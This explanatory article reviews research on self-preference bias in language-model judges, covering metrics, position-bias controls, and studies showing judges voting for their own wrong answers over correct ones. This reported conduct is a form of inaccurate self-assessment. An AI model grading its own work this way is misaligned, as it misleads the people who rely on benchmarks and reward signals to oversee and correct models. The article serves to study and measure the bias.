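# Self-preference bias when language models evaluate their own outputs

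## What self-preference is, and where models judge their own work

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do much of the grading of other models' answers. Self-preference bias is a model's tendency to rate text it generated above text of equal quality from another source.

Researchers began using models as graders because human experts are slow and expensive, and because open-ended questions have no answer key for a simple program to check against. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) provided the early justification for this practice in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. On their set of 80 two-turn questions, OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with human experts in 85% of the cases without a tie, compared with 81% agreement among the experts themselves.

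### Judges and verifiers

A judge is a language model that scores an answer or chooses the best of several. Suppose two models explain why the sky is blue. In pairwise comparison, the judge receives the question and both explanations, then names the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer scoring, it receives one explanation and returns a number, such as 7 out of 10. Zheng and colleagues note that both formats have drawbacks. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models, while single scores can miss small differences between answers and tend to shift when the judge model changes.

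A verifier has the narrower job of classifying a single answer as correct or incorrect. Given the sum 505579 + 900050 and the answer 1505629, a verifier should reject the answer, because the total is 1405629. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) included sums like this among its test tasks. The OpenAI study trained models to find flaws in answers, including their own.

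Researchers often use the probabilities a model assigns to its possible answers, as well as the answer it gives. For a yes/no question, they divide the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". For a rating from one to five, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, averaged the five possible ratings, weighting each by its probability. They then made these ratings comparable with pairwise choices by dividing each summary's rating by the sum of the two. In an example from their online summary of the paper, which has the same title, GPT-4 rates a summary by Claude 2 at 2.0 and its own summary of the same article at 3.0, so Claude's summary gets 2/(2+3) = 0.4 and GPT-4's gets 0.6. A result above 0.5 for GPT-4's own summary means it prefers its own work.

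### Where a model meets its own text

Models judge their own work most visibly in benchmarks. *ComplexIF* (2026), which tests how well models follow many instructions over several turns, uses OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B both as one of three judges and as a contestant. *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, has an automatic grader built on GPT-5. That grader agreed with human graders 65.7% of the time, while human graders agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. It agreed less closely with humans on work by capable OpenAI models, which *GDPval* links to self-preference. The models' capability probably explains part of the gap, since agreement was highest for weaker models, whose work is easier to tell from a professional's.

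Newer models still show self-preference bias. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practicing physicians and rank all the answers. Each model ranked its own answers higher, on average, than the other judges did. Developers also look for the effect. For example, Anthropic lists a "Claude self-preference evaluation" in the system card that reports its tests of Claude Mythos Preview.

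Models can also judge their own outputs during training. Reinforcement learning needs a reward, a number that determines which outputs the training makes more likely, and a model can supply that number for its own outputs. In *AudioRSI* (2026), a model that reasons about sound produces a group of reasoning paths for a question, and a copy of the model compares them in pairs. Each path's reward is its average result against the others, plus a separate reward for the final outcome. Besides producing wrong rankings, as it does in a benchmark, bias in a reward can change the next version of the model. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, worry most about recursive self-improvement, in which models help to make better models.

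In self-refinement, a model criticizes its own draft and rewrites it. In *CriticGen* (2026), one model scores its current answer, identifies the weaknesses, suggests a revision and then rewrites the answer under the same rubric. A model that scores its drafts too generously will leave faults uncorrected.

In best-of-n selection, the model produces n answers to the same question and keeps the one that scores highest, without rewriting any of them. Saunders and colleagues tried this with eight samples, which the model ranked by its own estimate of whether each contained a flaw.

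### Producing answers and judging them

Selection of this kind helps only if a model can tell its good answers from its bad ones. Most people in the field expect that it can, because judging an answer looks easier than producing one. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) calls this the working premise of best-of-n selection and several related methods. The usual name for this difference in difficulty is the generation-verification gap.

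*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) sketches an argument that checking an answer is easier than producing one. Producing an answer means searching a vast space of possibilities, while checking one does not. Anyone with a verifier can also produce answers by testing candidates until one passes. The difference between the two abilities is therefore the computation the search requires, and whether that search can always be avoided is the P versus NP question in computer science. The quality of an essay or a story can only be judged roughly, so selecting among candidates raises the expected quality but doesn't guarantee a good result. *The Future of Facts* (2026) distinguishes this computational gap from a factual one, the difference between recalling a name and picking it from a list.

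Saunders and colleagues had a model use its own flaw check to choose the better of two of its answers to the same question. They measured the gap as how much better the chosen answers were than the model's average answer. A chosen answer would beat a fresh sample half the time if the check were worthless, and at most 75% of the time if it were perfect. The gap was positive except on tasks that the models could not do at all. Saunders and colleagues also warn that evaluation is not always easier than generation. Zheng and colleagues found, for example, that seeing a wrong answer to a basic math problem sometimes misled GPT-4 into accepting it, even though GPT-4 could solve the problem when asked separately.

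A judge biased toward itself distorts this comparison, because its verdicts then reflect who wrote an answer as well as how good it is. If a model adds the same bonus to everything it wrote, the bonus cancels out when it chooses between two of its own answers, but in a yes/no check it can lead the model to accept wrong answers. An uneven bonus, such as a larger one for the answers most typical of the model, distorts both formats.

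*Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models check their own solutions to hard math problems step by step, and their verdicts agreed with human annotators more often than their steps were correct. The paper takes this as a hopeful sign that verifying is easier than solving. A verifier that approved every step would agree with the annotators exactly as often as the steps were correct, so only the margin above that level is evidence of judging ability. Leniency toward one's own work shrinks this margin, so a small margin may come from a model that cannot spot errors or from one that spots them mainly in other models' text.

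### Preference, bias and recognition

Self-preference means that a judge chooses its own answer or scores it higher, whether or not the answer deserves it. Self-preference bias is the part of this preference that the quality of the answer does not justify. Self-recognition is the ability to tell one's own text from text by others. Many papers, however, write "self-preference" when they mean the bias.

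A judge can give its own work high scores without being biased toward it. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models pick sets of story ingredients and then rate every model's sets on a seven-point scale, with no names attached. Kimi K2.6 rated its own sets 1.09 points above the rest, the largest gap of the ten. Nearly every other judge also put Kimi's sets among the best, so most of that gap looks deserved. *ComplexIF* shows another way this can happen. GPT-OSS 120B gave itself 2.8 points more than the other two judges gave it, but it also gave two unrelated models 3.0 and 3.9 points extra. It scored weak models higher than the other judges did and strong models lower, and it was itself one of the weak models.

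As Panickssery and colleagues point out, a model can prefer text that it generated without recognizing the text as its own. For example, it might score a certain style highly no matter who wrote the text. Experiments are needed to determine whether recognition causes the preference.

The word "self" means only that the same underlying model produced the text and judged it, usually in separate sessions with different instructions. It does not imply that the model has a notion of itself or remembers writing the answer.

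Some researchers extend self-preference to cover a model's family, meaning models from one developer that share a training lineage. Pombal and colleagues include the family in their definition of the bias. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), judges never score their own outputs, so only a preference for the family can show up. Shared lineage alone cannot explain the results of *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), in which models graded solutions to the 2025 USA Math Olympiad. OpenAI's o4-mini clearly favored solutions from OpenAI models, but Claude 3.7, from a rival company, also favored them, by 8.1%, while OpenAI's o3-mini gave them 3.7% fewer points.

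### Position bias and asking twice

Pairwise comparison is also prone to position bias, the well-known tendency to favor an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Position bias can be mistaken for self-preference or hide it. If an experimenter always put the judge's own answer first, a judge that favored first answers would appear to prefer its own.

Zheng and colleagues measured position bias by having GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, which produced pairs of very similar answers, and showing each judge every pair in both orders. GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict in 65.0% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46.2% and Claude-v1 in 23.8%. Claude-v1 favored the first answer in 75% of cases.

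The standard way to correct for the effect of answer order is to ask the judge twice, with the order swapped. In the strict version, an answer wins only if the judge chooses it both times, and a split verdict counts as a tie. Panickssery and colleagues instead averaged the judge's confidence over the two orders. If a judge puts 90% on whichever answer comes first, its own answer gets 0.9 in one order and 0.1 in the other, which averages to 0.5, or no preference. The correction mattered because swapping the order reversed the choice in 25% of cases for GPT-4, 58% for GPT-3.5 and 89% for Llama 2.

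Some newer judges are no more consistent than those three older ones. *BayesJudge* (2026) ran judges on a set of news summaries and found 908 pairs on which Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict depended on the order. In 794 of them it chose whichever summary came second both times, and in one it chose whichever came first both times. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had only 142 such pairs and favored one position much less strongly.

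Measured bias also depends on how the verdict is read. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, studied the shortcut of taking the verdict from the probabilities of a judge's first token, without letting it write a reply. The shortcut overstated position bias in every condition they tested. On pairs where the judge would not have opened with a verdict, it produced a reversal 89.7% of the time, compared with 47.5% when the judge wrote out its reply.

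The evidence seems to support treating split verdicts as ties. For the four judges in *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), verdicts agreed with the reference answer on 60–69% of the pairs where the verdict stayed the same after the answers were swapped, and on 47–51%, about chance, of the pairs where it changed. Position matters much less when one answer is plainly better. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), which compared a stronger Google model with a weaker one, the same model won overall in every run, whatever the order. But self-preference bias concerns answers of equal quality, where position can affect the verdict most. Swapping the order is therefore a basic precaution in any pairwise test of self-preference, though it does not reduce self-preference itself.

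### The first studies

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues first named the concern "self-enhancement bias", a term borrowed from social psychology. They compared six models' win rates under each model judge with their win rates under human graders. GPT-4 gave itself a 10% higher win rate than humans did, and Claude-v1 gave itself a 25% higher one. But GPT-3.5 did not favor itself, and the judges also favored some other models. Because the data were few and the differences small, they could not determine whether the bias existed. They also noted that a cleaner test would be difficult because it is hard to rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality.

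Later that year, *LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators* (Liu, Moosavi and Lin, 2023) examined an older kind of automatic grader for news summaries, such as BARTScore and T5Score. Instead of writing a verdict, these graders add up the log probabilities that a model assigns to each successive word of a summary, so a summary that the model would readily have written itself almost automatically gets a high score. Across 20 graders and 500 articles from each of two collections, graders tended to give higher scores to summaries from their own underlying model. The effect was stronger when the grader had no human-written summary to compare against. Some graders also rewarded length, which made the results harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues used human ratings to check whether the high scores were undeserved, but they had ratings for only about 100 summaries from each of two benchmarks and could not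 draw a firm conclusion. They still advised against grading a model's output with the same model.

Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, tested 16 chat models on 50 questions and called a model's preference for its own answers "egocentric bias". They showed every pair of answers in both orders. GPT-4 picked its own answer both times in 78% of comparisons and ChatGPT in 58%, where random choice would give 24%. But a strong model should usually choose its own answer over a weak model's, as Koo and colleagues acknowledged. They tried to rule out this explanation by measuring how closely each model's answers resembled reference answers, and found nearly equal scores for all. This is weak evidence, because a measure that barely separates GPT-4 from much smaller models probably misses most of what makes one answer better than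 another.

None of the three studies had enough reliable, independent verdicts on which answer in each pair was better. Similar doubts also apply to later work. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, rechecked earlier findings against a baseline for judges that are simply poor at the question, and only 51% of the examples remained statistically significant.

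## Separating bias from deserved preference with ground-truth labels

The early studies lacked ground-truth labels, which are verdicts from a source independent of the judge under test, such as an answer key for a math problem or a test suite that runs a piece of code. With these labels, researchers can measure self-preference bias as the rate at which a judge prefers its own answer minus the rate at which that answer deserves to win. If a judge picks its own answer in 74% of comparisons and that answer deserves to win in 60% of them, the bias is 14 percentage points.

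### Unearned credit and unrecognized merit

A single figure like this mixes two kinds of error, which Roytburg and colleagues separate with a short derivation. Let Acc be the share of comparisons in which the judge's own answer really is better. The judge votes for itself at one rate in those comparisons and at another rate in the rest, so its overall rate is a weighted average of the two:

Self-vote rate = Acc × (self-vote rate when its answer is better) + (1 − Acc) × (self-vote rate when its answer is worse)

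Subtracting Acc from both sides and rearranging gives the bias:

Bias = (1 − Acc) × (self-vote rate when its answer is worse) − Acc × (1 − self-vote rate when its answer is better)

Roytburg and colleagues call the first term "unearned credit", which counts the undeserved wins that the judge gives itself. The second term, "unrecognized merit", counts the wins that the judge deserves but gives to the other answer. Suppose a judge's answer is better in 60% of comparisons and worse in the other 40%, and the judge votes for itself in 90% of the former and 50% of the latter. Its unearned credit is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20, its unrecognized merit is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, and its bias is the difference, 0.14.

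A judge can have zero bias and still be inaccurate, because one term is subtracted from the other. If the two self-vote rates in the example were 30% and 80%, both terms would be 0.12 and the bias would be zero, but the judge would be wrong in 24% of comparisons. The bias also depends on how good the model is at the task, even when its behavior as a judge is the same. A judge that always votes for itself has a bias of 1 − Acc, which is 0.7 if the model deserves to win 30% of the time and 0.1 if it deserves to win 90% of the time.

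Roytburg and colleagues therefore focus on the self-vote rate when the judge's answer is worse, which measures harmful self-preference directly. This rate is better for comparing models, though it will also be high for a judge that is guessing on hard questions.

### Eleven judges and seven fixed opponents

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Wei-Lin Chen, Zhepei Wei and colleagues, 2025) is the largest early study built on ground-truth labels. It used 11 judges from three 2024 model families: five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, four Llama 3 models from Meta and two Gemma 2 models from Google. The judges ranged from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

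Every judge compared its own answers with those of the same seven opponents, ranging from the tiny Llama-3.2-1B to GPT-4o. Some earlier studies drew judges and opponents from the same pool of models, so each judge faced a different set of opponents and the results were hard to compare across judges.

The questions came from three benchmarks with checkable answers: MATH500 (500 math problems), MMLU (a sample of 1,000 multiple-choice questions on factual knowledge) and MBPP+ (short Python programming tasks, checked by running a test suite). The judge saw each pair of answers in both orders, without the models' names, and replied with a single letter to pick one answer or declare a tie. If it picked a different answer in each order, the result counted as a tie. If it picked an answer in one order and declared a tie in the other, the pick counted.

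Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues define three ratios, each averaged over the seven opponents:

- The self-preference ratio is the share of all comparisons in which the judge chose its own answer, whether or not it was right.
- The legitimate self-preference ratio uses only questions that exactly one of the two models answered correctly. Of the times the judge chose its own answer on these questions, it is the share in which that answer was the correct one.
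- The harmful self-preference propensity uses only questions that the judge got wrong and the opponent got right. It is the share of these on which the judge still chose its own answer.

The last of these is the self-vote rate when the judge's answer is worse, from the formula above. The formula has no term for the legitimate ratio, which is the share of the judge's self-votes that were deserved. It uses the share of deserved wins that the judge recognized instead. In the worked example, the judge recognized 90% of its deserved wins, but its self-vote rate was 0.74, of which only 0.54 was deserved, so its legitimate ratio would be 73%.

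Models that solved more problems also chose their own answers more often. The correlation between task accuracy and the self-preference ratio was about 0.8 on all three benchmarks. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer in 55% of comparisons, while Qwen2.5-3B did so in under 2%, largely because it declared so many ties.

Most of this preference was deserved. On MATH500 the legitimate share was about 95 to 97% for the largest models, and on the other two benchmarks it was between 81 and 89%. Models with higher task accuracy also tended to have higher judge accuracy, which is the share of questions with exactly one correct answer on which the judge picked that answer. The correlations were 0.795 on MATH500, 0.708 on MMLU and 0.899 on MBPP+. The paper concludes that better generators are better judges, and it recommends testing how well a model performs a task before trusting it to grade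 that task.

Self-preference is harmful when the judge's own answer is wrong and its opponent's is right. In these cases, Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer 86% of the time on MATH500 and 73% of the time on MMLU. Stronger models made fewer mistakes, but when they were wrong, they preferred their own answers more often than weaker models did. This pattern was clear on MATH500 and MMLU but less clear on MBPP+. Harmful self-preference fell on most tests when the judge reasoned in writing before its verdict.

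The 86% figure is less reliable than it looks because it is based on few questions. A strong model is seldom wrong on a problem that a weak opponent gets right. The figure is also an average of seven percentages, one for each opponent, and five of them are exactly 100%. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the experiment, they had only 20 examples for this judge, and its self-vote rate on them was 54.1%. They averaged the probability that the judge assigned to its own answer instead of counting votes, which probably accounts for some of the difference.

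The wording of the judges' instructions may explain some of the harmful self-preference. On MATH500 and MMLU, the instructions asked for the answer of better "quality" without mentioning correctness, while the labels were based only on the final answer. A judge could in principle prefer a clearly explained wrong solution to a terse right one. But the MBPP+ instructions did ask about accuracy, and harmful self-preference still averaged between 40 and 68%, so the wording can't be the whole explanation.

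### A judge that always picks itself

The study's design creates a problem for the claim that better generators are better judges, because one of the two answers being compared is always the judge's own. A judge that ignored the question and always picked its own answer would be right whenever that answer was right, so its judge accuracy would equal its win rate. The paper doesn't test for this. The calculations below check its conclusion using its published tables.

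Suppose a model judges its own answers against another model's on 100 questions that exactly one of them answered correctly. If a strong model is right on 90 and always picks its own answer, its judge accuracy is 90%. A weak model that is right on 30 and also always picks its own answer has an accuracy of 30%. The strong model looks like a far better judge, even though neither has any ability to judge. The table gives the accuracy of this judge and three other hypothetical judges at different win rates.

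| How the judge votes | Wins 30% | Wins 60% | Wins 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always for itself | 30% | 60% | 90% |
| At random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| For itself in 90% of cases when right and 60% when wrong | 55% | 70% | 85% |
| For itself in 80% of cases when right and 20% when wrong | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Judging behavior stays the same within each row, so any rise in accuracy from left to right comes from solving alone. The judge in the third row has some skill and leans somewhat toward itself, and its accuracy still rises by 30 points. The gain disappears only when a judge spots its own errors as well as it recognizes its own successes, as in the last row, or when it guesses. In general, each extra point of win rate adds accuracy points equal to the sum of the two self-vote rates, written as fractions, minus 1.

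When the opponents are fixed, a model's win rate closely tracks its task accuracy, so eleven judges that always picked themselves would produce a correlation close to 1. That is higher than any of the three correlations Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues found. This artifact could account for the whole correlation, so the correlation alone is not evidence that strong models judge well.

The artifact accounts for nearly all of Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy as a judge on MATH500. Against five of its seven opponents, the model chose its own answer every time that answer was wrong and the opponent's was right. Its judge accuracy in those five match-ups was still between 92 and 99%. All of its correct verdicts there were votes for itself, so a program that always picked Qwen's answer would have scored at least as well.

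A more direct test uses only the questions where the judge was wrong and the opponent right, because a judge can't score on these by picking itself. Accuracy on these questions is 100% minus the harmful rate. (The tables used here appear to leave out ties.) On MATH500, Llama-3.1-8B judged 70% of these questions correctly, and the much stronger Qwen2.5-72B judged 14% correctly. Across the 11 judges, the correlation between overall judge accuracy and accuracy on these questions is about −0.5 on MATH500, −0.8 on MMLU and −0.1 on MBPP+. The judges with the best overall scores were no better at picking the opponent's correct answer over their own wrong one, and on MATH500 and MMLU they were worse. Their advantage came entirely from questions where their own answer was right. They had more of these questions, and they probably also recognized their answer as correct on more of them.

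Not every judge in the study always picked its own answer, and some could clearly tell right answers from wrong ones. Against Gemma-2-2B on MATH500, Llama-3.3-70B chose its own answer in 29% of the cases where it was wrong. Since its overall judge accuracy in that match-up was 87%, it must have chosen its own answer in more than 87% of the cases where it was right. If it had always picked itself, the two rates would be equal. Qwen2.5-72B had a higher judge accuracy against the same opponent, 97%, but chose its own answer every time it was wrong. Someone choosing between the two on judge accuracy would therefore pick Qwen, even though it failed to identify any of its own mistakes.

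The averages aren't enough to work out how much of the correlation remains once win rate is removed. That would require subtracting each judge's win rate against each opponent from its judge accuracy. The difference would be the opponents' right answers that the judge accepted, minus its own right answers that it rejected. The strongest models can gain little on this measure however well they judge, because a judge that wins 98% of the time can add at most two points.

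The legitimate share has the same weakness. For a judge that always picked itself, it would also equal the win rate, so a share of 97% reflects the opponents as much as the judge. On MMLU, 93% of Qwen2.5-72B's self-votes were deserved against Llama-3.2-1B, but only 45% were against GPT-4o. "Mostly legitimate" is a fair description of a strong model's self-preference against mostly weaker models, but it shouldn't be assumed to hold between equally strong models, where benchmark rankings are usually decided.

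### When the judge's own answer is not in the pair

Studies in which models mostly judge other models' work avoid the problem. In *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025) ranked 15 models by the quality of their answers and again by how well they judged pairs of answers. Only about one pair in 15 included the judge's own answer. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.84 on one set of instructions and 0.97 on a harder, more technical set. A judge that always picked its own answer could not have produced these correlations.

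This is the best support for the claim, with some reservations. GPT-4o supplied the verdicts treated as correct for both rankings, so a model that shared its preferences would do well on both. The researchers also discarded more than half of the pairs because GPT-4o's verdict changed when the order was swapped, and the correlation was much lower without this step. However, a benchmark based on judging ability, combined with a rule-checked test of instruction following, closely matched a ranking of 23 models by human votes, which makes shared preferences less likely to explain the whole result.

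In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 models grade single answers by three other models as correct or incorrect. Models that answered more questions correctly were generally better graders, but the relationship was much weaker on individual questions. The researchers measured the correlation between a judge solving a question itself and correctly grading another model's answer to it. They controlled for whether that answer was right, since every judge called too many answers correct. The correlation was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 combinations of judge and dataset, and never above 0.5.

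The correlation between solving and judging ability rose by about 0.35 on average when Lin and colleagues gave each judge its own answer as a reference. A judge that grades against its own answer will be right mostly where that answer is right, so solving and judging become almost the same skill. Something similar may happen when the judge's own answer is one of the two candidates. The judge's mistakes also carry over into its grades, which can distort a benchmark. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used strong models' answers as the answer key and found that each one inflated the scores of weaker models, which often made the same mistakes.

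General ability also predicts some kinds of judging poorly. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) found that models' capabilities poorly predicted how well they judged the safety of responses, and that the best judge in one language was not always the best in another. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest general capability of seven judges but came last at noticing omissions in answers, while GPT-4o-mini, the least capable, tied for first. The exact order means little, because the test had only 50 items and the judges' scores were within 10 points of each other. Still, the result suggests that knowing a model's skill at the task is useful but doesn't replace testing it as a judge.

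Evaluators can also give the ground-truth labels to the judge. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), a collection of human-written puzzles with verified answers, had Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol grade the same outputs from nine models using a clean reference answer. None of the three favored its own family, and switching judges changed each model's score by at most 1.6 points. These judges are far more capable than those of 2024, so the result can't separate the effect of the reference answer from the effect of better judges. The result also applies only to tasks with a known correct answer, which excludes most of the open-ended work that people use model judges for.

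## Comparing a judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer

A judge that picks its own wrong answer over a correct one may be biased toward itself, or it may not know which answer is right. The rate of harmful self-preference can't distinguish these explanations, because it includes only questions the judge answered wrongly. A model that can't solve a problem will often fail to recognize the correct solution. If it guesses, it will pick its own answer about half the time, producing a harmful self-preference rate of about 50% without any bias toward itself.

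Roytburg and colleagues compare such a judge to a student facing a multiple-choice question on material the student never mastered. The student may guess or rely on surface cues, such as which option sounds more confident. A judge that relies on such cues can vote for its own wrong answer far more or far less than half the time, again without favoring itself. To find out how much of the harmful rate arises this way, they replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer and measured how the vote changed.

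### The matched answer

The control, which Roytburg and colleagues call the Evaluator Quality Baseline, works as follows:

1. Take a question on which the judge's own answer is worse than an opponent's, according to a ground-truth label.
2. Show the judge the two answers in both orders, and average the probability it gives to its own.
3. Find another model whose answer to the same question also loses to that opponent. This is the matched answer.
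4. Show the judge the matched answer against the same opponent's answer, again in both orders, and average the probability it gives to the matched answer.
5. Subtract the second average from the first.

For each question, then:

Difference = P(vote for own wrong answer) − P(vote for matched wrong answer)

Suppose the question is how many primes lie below 30. The judge answered 9, the opponent correctly answered 10, and a third model answered 11. The judge gives its own answer a probability of 0.70 in one order and 0.50 in the other, for an average of 0.60. It gives the third model's answer 0.62 and 0.48, for an average of 0.55. The judge chose badly in both comparisons, and only the difference of 0.05, out of 0.60, depends on the answer being its own. If several other models gave wrong answers, the mean of their averages is subtracted instead.

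A paired t-test then checks whether the average difference is larger than chance would produce:

t = mean difference ÷ (standard deviation of the differences ÷ √N)

N is the number of questions. The test is paired because each difference compares two votes on the same question with the same opponent, so the question's difficulty largely cancels out. With a mean difference of 0.05, a standard deviation of 0.20 and 100 questions, t is 2.5. A judge with no preference for itself would produce a value that high less than 1% of the time. With only 16 questions, t would be 1, which is weak evidence of self-preference.

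### How much self-preference was left

Roytburg and colleagues applied the control to four earlier studies. Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues supplied the math, factual and coding questions, and Panickssery and colleagues supplied the news summaries. A 2025 study by Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues supplied general instructions, translations and questions about common misconceptions, and one by Mahbub and Feng supplied reading comprehension. Together, the four studies covered nine datasets and 37,448 evaluation pairs, and most of the judges were models from 2024.

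On average, 89.6% of the measured self-preference also appeared with a matched wrong answer from another model. The difference between the two was significantly above zero in 28 of the 54 combinations of judge and dataset, and zero or negative in 21. With 54 tests, a few will pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. A strict correction for this would leave 19 of the 28 significant, so some judges do favor their own wrong answers.

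The 89.6% figure is a share of the harmful rate, which is above zero for any imperfect judge. Outside the news summaries, the judges in the study's main results table gave an average of about 39% of the vote to their own wrong answers and 34% to matched wrong answers from another model. Most of the 39% is therefore ordinary judging error. The remaining 5 points are the extra vote an answer gets for being the judge's own, which can be enough to change the order of closely ranked models.

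Individual judges also vary widely around that average. The table below gives six of the 54 combinations, with rates in percent and differences in percentage points.

| Judge and task | Own wrong answer | Matched wrong answer | Difference | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, math (MATH500) | 54.1 | 34.1 | 20.0 | 20 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, factual knowledge (MMLU) | 65.4 | 42.1 | 23.3 | 58 |
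| Llama-3.1-8B, math (MATH500) | 32.9 | 37.6 | −4.7 | 129 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, general instructions (AlpacaEval) | 49.8 | 50.0 | −0.2 | 1,476 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, general instructions (AlpacaEval) | 22.3 | 10.4 | 11.9 | 873 |
| GPT-4, news summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | 49.2 | 67.0 | −17.8 | 59 |

The two Qwen judges on AlpacaEval show why the control matters. The tiny model picks the wrong answer about half the time whoever wrote it, as if guessing. The large model rejects most wrong answers but is about twice as likely to accept one that it wrote itself. Judged by the harmful rate alone, the tiny model would look more than twice as biased as the large one. Among the six Qwen2.5 judges on this dataset, the harmful rate falls steadily as the models grow, while the difference from the control is near zero for the three smallest and then rises with size. On MMLU, the difference rises with every step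 in size, from 2.8 points for the 3-billion-parameter model to 19.3 for the 72-billion-parameter one.

Qwen2.5-72B's result on MATH500 is statistically significant, but it rests on only 20 questions, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 30 points. Some of the more alarming rates for this judge also have little to do with self-preference. When its opponent was Mistral-7B, a small model, it gave its own wrong answers 99.6% of the vote and another model's matched wrong answers almost 95%. So it rejected Mistral's correct answers nearly every time, whichever wrong answer they were compared with. This may explain some of the 100% rates that Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues found for the same judge.

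The results for news summaries are the hardest to interpret. GPT-4's vote for its own losing summaries was close to 50%, and its vote for the matched ones was much higher, so the difference fell well below zero. GPT-3.5 showed the same pattern. This may reflect the quality of the summaries rather than a bias of the judges against themselves, because the matched summaries came from newer models (Llama-3.1-405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes-3-405B for GPT-4). A summary from one of these models might lose narrowly where GPT-4's lost badly, and a judge would then be right to treat the two differently. The labels are also less certain than for math, since another model, GPT-5.2, decided which summary was better.

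### When both models make the same mistake

The control assumes that the only relevant difference between the two wrong answers is which model wrote them. That assumption fails in opposite directions depending on whether the answers share an error.

Suppose a judge names Sydney as the capital of Australia, the opponent correctly names Canberra, and the matched answer from another model is also Sydney. The judge gives Sydney 90% of the vote in both comparisons, so the difference is zero. This is the right result if the aim is to test whether the judge favors text because it wrote it. But the judge still preferred its own wrong answer, because it rated that answer as correct. On a leaderboard, the judge's model would gain an undeserved win over every model that answered Canberra. The subtraction can't detect this advantage because other models that answered Sydney would gain it too.

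Suppose the matched answer is Melbourne, and the judge gives it 40%. The 50-point difference may come entirely from the judge's belief about Australia, so a positive difference doesn't prove that the judge recognized its own text or favored its own style.

Different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compared 71 models on MMLU questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, versus 33% by chance. On a second set of questions, most with ten options, they did so 42% of the time, versus 13% by chance. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, even when they came from different companies.

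Later tests also found different models giving the same wrong answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a benchmark of legal questions, the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Free-form answers can match too. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) describes a chemistry problem that all four models in a panel answered with 1900 kJ/mol. The answer key gave 11.44 kJ/g, which is the same quantity per gram, so the models had shared a convention about units. If models keep converging on the same errors, comparing a judge's wrong answer with a matched one from another model will cancel more of the preference that comes from the judge agreeing with an answer.

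Roytburg and colleagues partly tested whether the judge's belief in the final answer was the whole cause. On the math, factual and coding questions, they repeated the analysis using only matched answers with the same final answer as the judge's, so that only the reasoning and wording differed. If belief in the final answer were the whole cause, the difference should have vanished. Averaged over the three benchmarks, it shrank from 12.8 to 7.9 points for Qwen2.5-72B, stayed at about 12 for Qwen2.5-32B, and rose from 4.4 to 13.5 for Llama-3.3-70B. The difference changed sign for three of the 11 judges, though all three had been within a point of zero.

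These larger judges therefore favor their own text for some reason besides the final answer. The reason could be the style or agreement with individual reasoning steps, which the test leaves in place. The researchers did not run the opposite test, using only matched answers that gave a different wrong result. Comparing the two tests would show how much the judge's agreement with an answer adds to its vote.

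### Whether the matched answers are equally bad

Two answers can both be labeled as losers even if one is worse than the other. To check for this, Roytburg and colleagues compared each judge's win rate against an opponent with the win rate of the models that supplied its matched answers. The correlation was about 0.85, so strong judges mostly got matched answers from strong models. The results hardly changed when they left out matched answers from the judge's own family or when they required more matched answers per question.

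These checks are reassuring about averages, but a subtler mismatch could still produce the pattern in the results. Pombal and colleagues had 12 judges check programs written by the same 12 models and found that stronger models' mistakes were harder to judge (a rank correlation of −0.71 between a model's pass rate and the judges' accuracy on its failures). The strongest judge in a study is compared only with weaker models, so the matched answers will tend to contain more obvious mistakes than its own. The judge will reject them more readily, and the difference will be positive even without bias. The reverse holds for the weakest judge. This would make large models look biased toward themselves and small ones slightly biased against themselves, which is roughly what the table shows.

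In a robustness test, Roytburg and colleagues limited the comparison to the two models closest to the judge in accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B's average difference fell from 12.8 to 7.9 points, Qwen2.5-32B's from 11.6 to 3.9 and Llama-3.3-70B's from 4.4 to 2.1. Most of the negative differences among the smaller judges also moved toward zero. Only Qwen2.5-72B's difference remained more than two standard errors above zero. They fairly describe the results as directionally consistent, but the size of the change suggests that unequal mistakes account for part of the difference. Having fewer matched answers also makes the estimates noisier, which may explain some of the lost significance.

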